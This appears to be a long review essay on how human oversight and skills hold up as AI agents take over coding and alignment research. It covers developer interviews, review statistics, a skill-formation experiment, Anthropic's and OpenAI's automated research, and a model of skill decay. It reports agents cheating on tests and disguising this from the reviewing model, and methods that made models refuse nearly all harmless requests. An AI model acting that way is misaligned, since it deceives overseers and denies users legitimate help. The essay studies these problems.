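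Much of their evidence came from small studies of early coding assistants, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Vaithilingam and colleagues compared programmers using one of these, GitHub's Copilot, with programmers using ordinary autocomplete. The Copilot users failed to finish their tasks more often, and those who finished were no faster. Checking the suggestions took time, and some people kept debugging code that was never going to work. In other studies, programmers said that errors were harder to see in code they hadn't written, and many coped with long suggestions by scanning for familiar keywords. Simkute and colleagues found a parallel in stock trading. Traders who switched from making trades to monitoring automated ones could not follow them in real time, so they watched summaries instead and missed more.

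The writing studies in their review suggest that the quality of the work depends on which part of the job the AI does. Both expert and inexpert copywriters produced worse advertisements when the AI wrote most of the text than when it only commented on what they wrote.

Simkute and colleagues used the argument mainly to explain why people were losing productivity with AI. That part has aged badly because coding tools have improved a great deal since, but their account of how people's role changed has held up better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which 319 knowledge workers reported on 936 real uses of generative AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This is weak evidence of automation bias, since people may be most confident in AI on easy tasks that need little thought.

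### How developers supervise coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. Most of the developers had programmed for at least seven years and used agents every day.

The programmers set limits beforehand, for example by listing files that the agent must never delete. They drafted a plan with the agent, split the job into small pieces, and reviewed the code at the end. Very little of this supervision resembled watching a control panel. Most of them never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, perhaps because the pieces were small and the agent finished quickly. They didn't exactly take over when it went wrong, either. One developer, who had found that an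 agent rarely recovers after a correction, would stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) similarly describes developers putting most of their effort into the plan so that they would have less to supervise later. Some had several agents criticise a plan and used the disagreements to find gaps. Planning may help developers keep track of the work, if Onnasch and colleagues are right that people stay aware by choosing the actions.

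But many developers then relied too much on the plan when they reviewed the finished code. They treated it as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and some checked the plan instead of the code, even though an agent may depart from its plan as it works. One developer who relied on plans in this way had also learned "as a hard lesson" that an agent can make an important technical decision and forget it hours later. These developers did not compare the code with its description, a task that Chen and colleagues gave to an automated checker.

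The developers also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are small programs that run the code and check its output, and reading their results is much faster than reading the code. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. This could work if the tests covered everything the program was supposed to do, but some developers had the agent write them. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that when an agent can run its checker during development, a passing score doesn't mean it built what the user asked for. Wen and colleagues' agents, which worked out test answers by resubmitting predictions, are an extreme case of the same problem.

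Two other shortcuts were skimming summaries for anything odd and trusting the agent with unfamiliar material. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but even a careful reviewer may not recognise a mistake in a language they have just learned. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

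Unlike those who took shortcuts, one developer read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how it worked. The same developer could be strict about one project and relaxed about another, and several let agents run freely on prototypes.

Even careful reviewers felt distant from the code. One who wanted to make a change as small as a font size first spent quite a while working out the agent's code. The developer still knew how to program, but had lost situation awareness, or never had it, because they had not built this program.

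Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations when developers have too much to check. But interviews show only what developers say they do, and nobody counted the errors that got through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites these interviews as evidence that overseers are getting worse. It adds "approval fatigue", in which people click to let an agent continue so often that they stop noticing what they approve. The two papers are not independent, since Passi worked on both.

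### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures how review changed at an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year, counted in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. The company paid for AI tools without limit and gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

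In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The typical change had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By then the company was labelling about 90 per cent of changes as AI-written. He and colleagues cautiously estimate that using AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times, and that the rest of the increase came from a general rise across the company. They are surer that AI raised output than of how much, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

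The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the fall in human review was in reviews where somebody wrote a comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and there were more reviewers, so people weren't doing less reviewing in total, but there was far more to review. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

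Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, and they didn't approve AI-written changes automatically. AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging.

He and colleagues then looked for signs of damage, such as reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, often because it broke something. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and the share did not rise among developers who started using AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix for that part of the code than to open a new feature.

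One reading is that reducing human review did no harm. Human reviewers had already been approving about half of all changes without comment. If they had been catching many serious faults that the AI reviewers missed, reverts should have risen once people reviewed fewer changes. The AI reviewers may be good enough for this job, and most of the earlier human review may have achieved little.

The other reading is that revert rates couldn't have shown the harm. Programmers usually revert a change only if they notice a fault soon and can trace it to that change. They won't revert one over a security hole that nobody has found or a design that will make next year's work harder. He and colleagues also found that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times at the April 2026 level of AI use, while all changes had grown 1.8 times. They had no records of which faults were fixed, so they can't say whether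 developers were repairing old code or the AI's new code. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out other harms.

The second reading is more persuasive on whether people could still take over. A revert rate reflects the combined work of human and AI reviewers, so it could stay flat while the AI reviewers improved and the people got worse. The company had no measure of how well people checked code without AI, and its normal work would not have produced one, whereas the Polish hospitals happened to have days when the AI was off.

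*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it examined, 79.0 per cent of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human review comments per line fell in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. It proposes testing whether developers understand the code they accept.

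### Learning a new library with an AI assistant

Most reviewers at He and colleagues' company presumably learned to program before coding agents existed, so they are like Bainbridge's former manual operators. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn when AI is available from the start.

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. More than half had been coding for seven years or longer. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and code that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o,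 that could write the whole solution if asked.

The developers then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It asked them to find errors, read code and explain concepts, but not to write code, since an AI tool or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes.

The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15 percentage points, and The Decoder read their chart as scores of about 50 per cent with AI and 65 per cent without. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. If AI made no difference, one that large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. It probably understates the time saved, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone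 with AI finished it.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. More of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding Trio. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught people how the library works. This fits Bainbridge's view of how operators come to understand a plant. Debugging is also the skill a developer most needs when an agent's code fails.

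Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| What the developer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
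| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly check and fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people in the top three rows all had to think about how the code worked. Asking the AI to explain code it has just written may be a quick remedy, since it took less than five minutes longer than handing everything over, but only two people did this. Developers also chose their own methods, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious, or may have understood this kind of programming better to begin with. Testing whether the methods themselves help would require assigning developers to them at random. The extra effort of retyping the AI's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as those who pasted it.

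These results seem to conflict with the Kraków study, in which endoscopists who trained with AI later found more adenomas without it. The Kraków trainees still had to search the bowel themselves, and the AI showed them what they might have missed, whereas the chat assistant could do the programmer's whole task. AI may help learners when it comments on their work and hold them back when it does the work for them, as with the copywriters. The Kraków study was very small, though, so this is a guess.

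Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents need even less from the user. An experiment by Balepur and colleagues, summarised in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), gives this some support. Coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, a task close to a takeover, they lost most of their lead over people who had worked without one.

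### Why long-term decline is still unmeasured

Shen and Tamkin's experiment tested skill formation in a session of about an hour, with developers who had no knowledge of Trio to lose, so it can't show whether programmers lose skills over years of using AI. It also can't show how long the gap lasts. A developer who kept using Trio every week might catch up the first time something broke, or might fall further behind by handing each new problem to the AI. The developers took the quiz straight after the tasks, and they had little reason to learn, because Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as they could for a flat fee.

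Margondai and colleagues found only company usage data and self-reports on whether software engineers are losing skills, and they describe the situation as "documented concern, causal evidence pending". They also cite counterevidence from calculators, which improved students' skills according to two reviews covering 79 and 54 classroom studies. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a coding agent can make that kind of decision too. Margondai and colleagues treat this difference as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

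An employer could test its programmers without AI before and after months of working with it, but keeping AI out of the tests would be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin got a reliable comparison only after they moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

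## Alignment researchers at AI laboratories in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did alignment research with very little help. Wen and colleagues set nine agents to work on one problem in April, and Chen and colleagues gave ten problems to agents running on a newer model in August. In both studies, people attempted the same kind of problem for comparison. The studies show which parts of the research people still did and how the agents compared with people on the rest.

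### The August study: ten failures and a score

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, so they could use scores to tell whether a fix worked. Besides deception and sycophancy, the ten included jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because it is disguised), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading), power seeking and hiding uncertainty.

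The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covers:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that answers honestly 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had three to five benchmarks for each failure, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed and takes the matching root (the cube root for three benchmarks). A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, so an agent could not make up for ignoring one benchmark by excelling on another.

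According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. Chen and colleagues also had an AI model hold conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure, although the same AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the conversations.

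The evidence on side effects is weaker. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' general capabilities. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, but that scores for following instructions fell after the fixes for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test had only 200 questions, and a method failed it only if the score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. None of the ten drops was significant, but it is unlikely that all ten scores would fall by chance. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged. A researcher who looked only at whether the fixes passed would not learn that they probably made the models worse at following instructions.

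At the end of the study, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a task closer to a laboratory's real work. It had to fix alignment failures in a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. Sonnet 5's result came from the same kind of test conversation it had been optimising its score in, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

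### Agents against 28 researchers

For the human comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each picked the failure they were most confident they could fix and had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method. They could use AI to search for papers and help with writing, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert reviewed every proposal. Chen and colleagues accepted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, and carried them out themselves.

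The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's example is deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent. But those figures compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. The agents' lead over the best human proposal for deception was about 20 per cent.

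The biggest problem with the comparison is that the researchers could not iterate. An agent whose method made one benchmark worse saw the score and tried something else, but a researcher whose idea had the same flaw got a zero because of the geometric mean and had no chance to fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. The researchers might have done much better if they could have run even two or three versions.

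Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Scores vary a little by luck, so the highest is likely to be a lucky one. They add that researchers at leading laboratories may have more time and stronger reasons to develop good ideas than the people hired for the study. They therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, on a scale people can't match, rather than as a direct comparison.

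Chen and colleagues tested whether people could propose a training method, but not whether the same people could find the fault in one of the agents' methods, which is closer to a reviewer's job.

### Starting from a researcher's idea

The agents did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to start from. Each agent first had to carry out the idea faithfully, and could then improve it or replace it with a better one.

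Chen and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't test whether human ideas help, because all the runs, with or without a human idea, began with a survey of published research. The agents relied heavily on those publications. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one technique from a 2023 paper. When the agents repeated the sycophancy search without the survey, they closed about 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29, but Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

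The researchers' ideas also resembled what the agents found for themselves. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training a model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. A starting idea adds little if the agents will reach it within hours anyway. In a separate test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents explored more widely at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

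A person may not need to choose the first method to try when a failure is known and has good benchmarks. The experiment doesn't show who would recognise a failure that has no benchmark yet, or whether a less experienced reviewer could judge the finished methods as well.

Another test by Chen and colleagues shows why somebody has to look beyond the benchmark scores. They repeated the search on two failures, power seeking and sycophancy, but let the agents train only with methods that an AI judge found surprising. These methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the test conversations, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the new method for sycophancy was barely better than no training.

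### What people did and what a second AI did

| Stage | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the runs | Chose the failures, the benchmarks and the models to train; read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark | Surveyed the published research |
| During the runs | Nothing that the agents had to wait for | Proposed, coded and trained the methods; approved the code; compared it with the write-up |
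| After the runs | Decided on further tests and interpreted the results | Searched the logs for cheating and reviewed every suspicious one; sorted the methods by type and complexity |

Most of the human judgement went into the benchmarks, before any agent started work. If people inspected 25 questions for each scored benchmark and for the hidden one, they read a total of 1,000 to 1,500 questions and as many answers. They also had to decide whether a model had enough room to improve, and whether a very low score meant that the model behaved badly or could not do the task at all.

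These choices largely determined whether the research was good. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents improve a model's score on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2 per cent on another prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12 per cent on a third.

A similar experiment on jailbreaks ran into a problem that someone who has trained models might expect. Some of the agents' methods taught the model to refuse nearly everything, which can produce an excellent safety score. In the worst case, the model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests. On one benchmark, the methods that made the model refuse too much closed 95 per cent of the gap, while the acceptable ones closed 43 per cent. Chen and colleagues caught the problem because they had included a check on harmless requests. Without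 it, the over-cautious methods would have ranked highest.

People also had the agents' 1,601 write-ups to read. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The study's figures on the types and complexity of the agents' methods came from AI models that sorted the write-ups.

The second AI, which approved code and looked for cheating, was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents. In some of the 2.4 per cent of methods that it confirmed as cheating, the agent had tried to disguise what it was doing from the model reviewing it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. A checker built on the same model as the agents may also have the same blind spots, and the log will not show faults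 that neither recognises.

### The April study and its human authors

Wen and colleagues used nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one in the August study. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weaker and the stronger model, while the two researchers who tuned older methods by hand recovered 23%. The agents worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, at a cost of about $18,000.

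This is a fairer comparison than the one in August, since the two researchers could see their results and try again. But they were tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that letting the agents score their attempts as often as they liked made the final test partly a practice test.

They therefore tried the agents' two best ideas on other kinds of task. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the best human result. The other worked in mathematics but made coding worse.

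Wen and colleagues also did much work that these scores don't reflect. They assembled three sets of test questions and removed patterns that might give the answers away, for instance by making correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty. The agents found other patterns in the mathematics and coding questions, so Wen and colleagues used those two sets only to test finished ideas. They also patched the tests as the agents found new ways around them, and disqualified results that depended on cheating.

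Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, mentioned none of this when he discussed the study in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He wrote that machines able to propose their own research directions effectively would remove "the only meaningful role a human played" in the work. Four months later, the agents in the August study did about as well with their own directions as with human ones, but people still had to build the tests and notice when the agents were getting around them. Anthropic concluded in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its post about the April study, that human oversight was still essential and that people would need to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

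Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each started from a deliberately vague idea than when they started from specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small experiment first to see whether an idea was worth pursuing. A laboratory that wants a person to approve every stage of the research may therefore have to accept worse results.

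Several of the agents' successes were in directions the researchers had expected to fail, so in this study, at least, experienced people were not reliable judges of which ideas would work. They were better at judging finished work. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. But they were unusually well prepared, because they had built the tests themselves and two of them had just spent a week on the problem. They expect future agents to produce ideas that are hard for people to verify.

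### Research without a score

In both studies, the agents could use a number to tell whether they were improving. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such number for their two open-ended questions, and the original researchers rejected both results. The agent whose paper Africa and Voudouris rejected ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had beaten 28 researchers on Chen and colleagues' benchmarks.

Someone had to judge whether the character traits in the agent's paper were a fair sample, because no benchmark could have settled it. Africa and Voudouris had spent months on the same question. Chen and colleagues supplied their judgement at the start, as a set of tests, whereas in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment people supplied it at the end, by reading a finished paper.

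Giving the same two papers to reviewers who know the field but have never worked on these questions would show how much those months contributed. This matters because laboratories can't often arrange a check like the one Kirgis and colleagues used. Few research questions have people who have just answered them by hand, and laboratories use agents largely to avoid that work.

### Everyday research at Anthropic

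The two Anthropic studies were experiments, but agents also do much of the routine work at the laboratories. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). Anthropic rated its work from internal records, including Slack messages. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work (level 4), up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent is at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no work at level 5.

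At the "leads" level, a person makes a general request and Claude completes most of the task. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's definition, which says the person then "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They point out that a person can do this without understanding the work. The definition covers both someone who reads the code and reruns the analysis before approving it and someone who glances at a summary.

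The index covers all of Anthropic's AI research, not only alignment. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research went to safety, but the share was about 12 per cent in AI-driven research. This might mean that safety researchers use agents more heavily than their colleagues do. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same computing power as going to safety monitoring. If that is right, some of it may have been used to monitor the agents.

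Monitoring at Anthropic is itself mostly automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked at least 21,000 actions. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. These systems look for dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, so the 50 cases don't measure how much research people review. They do show how much reviewers depend on the filter, because reviewers can't tell which cases it should have sent them but didn't.

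Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described the company's progress as a series of steps. Bodkin and colleagues report that he places Anthropic at a step where people manage development "by exception", getting involved only when something needs attention. At the next step, which the company is working towards, Claude starts most of the agents itself and people oversee hundreds or thousands at once.

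### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

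By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a member of its research staff. In May, the agents' total had still been lower than the staff's. To follow all of it, each staff member would have to review about three days of agents' work every day, on top of their own.

Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The figure also doesn't distinguish a researcher who spots a hidden error from one who says "that didn't work, try again". Bodkin and colleagues make the same objection, though they consider the intervention rate the nearest thing the companies publish to a measure of understanding.

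OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research activity. Every category grew between January and August, some noticeably, including technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. But OpenAI measured the amount of text, and a decision to abandon a project takes far less text than the project's code. The small share is therefore weak evidence that people are doing the planning.

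Researchers also seem to ask one another for less technical help. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance has fallen this year and one team has stopped holding them. Posts have also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for support. OpenAI presents this as relief from a bottleneck, which it probably is. But Shen and Tamkin suspected that programmers learned a new library largely by fixing their own errors, and researchers may similarly learn less when an agent repairs a broken experiment for them.

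Newcomers have the most to lose from this. An AI "research intern" does an intern's tasks, but a human intern is also learning to be a researcher. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. The reporter added that human internships at OpenAI would probably be scarce. If laboratories take on fewer interns, fewer people will later have the experience that Africa and Voudouris used when they reviewed the agent's paper.

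### Staff who no longer read the code

Some of the people doing this work say they have stopped following it closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that human researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research". He said they increasingly depended on the models even to see what was going on, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that he and his colleagues had no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's latest model, to read what the first had produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

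An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This person seems to have lost situation awareness. Selsam's remark covers both losing the will to check and losing the ability to. A researcher who has lost the will may still be able to check, but trying harder can't restore a lost ability. Roon's remark is about volume, or perhaps about code that has become too difficult to read, and doesn't by itself suggest either problem.

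These are short comments from three people, and people with stronger feelings are more likely to post. None is specifically about alignment research. Anthropic's study of its own software developers found more mixed opinions. Some staff worried about losing deeper technical competence or becoming less able to supervise Claude's output, while others welcomed the chance to think at a higher level. Staff also reported learning faster. As with Ebbatson's pilots, people's sense of their own skills may not match how they would perform on a test.

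Some figures fit the staff's account, at least for code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's work. A laboratory in that position can review less, slow down or hand more of the reviewing to AI, and roon describes the third option.

Reviewers can reasonably hand some kinds of checking to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun the code and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. An agent could therefore do much of the rerunning that a sceptical reviewer would otherwise do by hand. But Africa and Voudouris objected to how the agent had chosen what to measure in the paper they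 rejected, and rerunning that paper's code would probably have reproduced its numbers.

### Why none of this measures skill loss

No laboratory has published a measurement of whether its alignment researchers are losing skills. Anthropic's index measures how much work Claude does, and OpenAI's figures measure how much people use agents and how often they step in. Bodkin and colleagues note that none of these metrics measures whether staff understand the work, and that neither company has set a threshold on them at which it would limit automation.

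The intervention rate could even be misleading. If it falls from half of long tasks to a quarter next year, agents may be making fewer mistakes, or researchers may be noticing fewer of them. These explanations call for opposite responses, but the rate would be the same in either case.

The human comparisons in the two Anthropic studies come closer to measuring skill decay, because they recorded what people could do largely by hand. But each group of researchers did this only once. Nobody knows whether the same people would have done better two years earlier, when they relied less on agents, or how they would do two years later. Both teams wanted to compare the agents with people, much as the Polish hospitals wanted to know whether AI helped. To detect skill decay, they would have to bring the same people back and give them new problems of equal difficulty.

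Even that would test the wrong ability for much of what researchers now do. Someone who is slow to invent a training method may still quickly notice that a benchmark rewards refusing everything. A test of the ability to spot faults would give researchers finished work with known faults and count how many they found without an automated checker. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment came closest to this, but it used only two papers, had no agreed list of faults, and relied on judges who had recently done the research themselves.

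## A model of why better automated checkers leave people less prepared

In September 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a mathematical model of how well people might spot faults on their own as automated checkers improve. They argue that an organisation with a better checker has less reason to keep its people in practice. Such an organisation may catch more errors while the checker works, but far fewer when the checker first becomes unavailable. The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because preventing it would cost more than it saved, whereas Bainbridge wrote about designers who gave little thought to the operator.

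### A scale for checking skill

Suppose a reviewer reads many pieces of research, some of which contain a particular error, such as test data that leaked into the training data. Each piece makes the reviewer more or less suspicious. Flawed pieces arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some sound work looks odd and some flawed work looks fine. Signal detection theory measures the gap between the two averages in standard deviations and calls it the sensitivity index, or d′. An experimenter can calculate it from a test:

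d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. The formula counts false alarms because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound work, the formula becomes

share of errors caught = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

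where Φ turns a position on the curve back into a share. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 catches 5 per cent of errors, which is no better than flagging work at random. A d′ of 1.645 catches half of them, and a d′ of 3 catches 91 per cent.

Evidence from independent sources adds up in squares. Imagine that a reviewer takes four independent looks at a paper, each with a d′ of 1, and adds up the suspicion. The gap between flawed and sound work becomes four times as wide, while the random variation only doubles, because some of it cancels out. The combined d′ is therefore 2, and its square is 4, the sum of the four separate squares. Gan and Gan apply this rule to three sources:

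d′² = 0.25 + K + G

At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the organisation catches a fraction Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645) of the errors. The 0.25 represents what people can detect with no training in this kind of error, K is the unaided checking skill that training and practice add, and G is the evidence from the automated checker. G falls to zero when the checker is unavailable.

### Three organisations with different checkers

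Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each chooses how much skill to maintain to minimise its total cost, including all the harm from the errors it misses. The table gives the skill each has settled on after a long time with a working checker.

| Checker | G | K | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
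| Least informative | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% |

For the organisation with the least informative checker, the sum 0.25 + 5.12 + 2.25 is 7.62, and its square root is 2.760. Subtracting 1.645 leaves 1.115, and Φ(1.115) is 86.8 per cent. Without the checker, the sum is 5.37, its square root is 2.317, and the result is 74.9 per cent. Gan and Gan print 75.0 because they rounded K for the table.

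With the most informative checker, the sum is 16.73, its square root is 4.090, and the organisation catches 99.3 per cent of errors. Without the checker, the sum is 0.73 and its square root is 0.854, which is below the threshold of 1.645, so the organisation catches only 21.5 per cent. People with no relevant training would catch 12.6 per cent.

The gap then narrows, because the organisation starts rebuilding its skill at once. After ten periods without a checker, it catches 71.5 per cent of errors, against 77.8 per cent for the organisation that had the least informative checker. The 21.5 per cent figure is the worst case, which follows a long spell with a working checker. Averaged over all the interruptions in Gan and Gan's simulations, the same organisation catches 28.2 per cent in the first period.

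### Why the organisation lets the skill go

An extra unit of skill improves detection much less when the checker is good. In the formula, raising a team's K from 0.48 to 1.48 increases detection from 53 to 64 per cent with the least informative checker, but only from 99.3 to 99.5 per cent with the most informative one. The same increase in K would add about 16 percentage points when the checker is unavailable, but in the model that happens only a fifth of the time.

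The organisation also has to keep spending to maintain skill, because it loses 15 per cent of it each period. It can replace the loss by training people, which is cheap at first and then increasingly expensive, or by having them do some of the routine work by hand, which is slower than using the machine. Maintaining a K of 5.12 takes the maximum amount of manual practice plus some training, and costs 0.68 per period in the model's units. Maintaining a K of 0.48 takes a little training and no manual practice, and costs 0.02.

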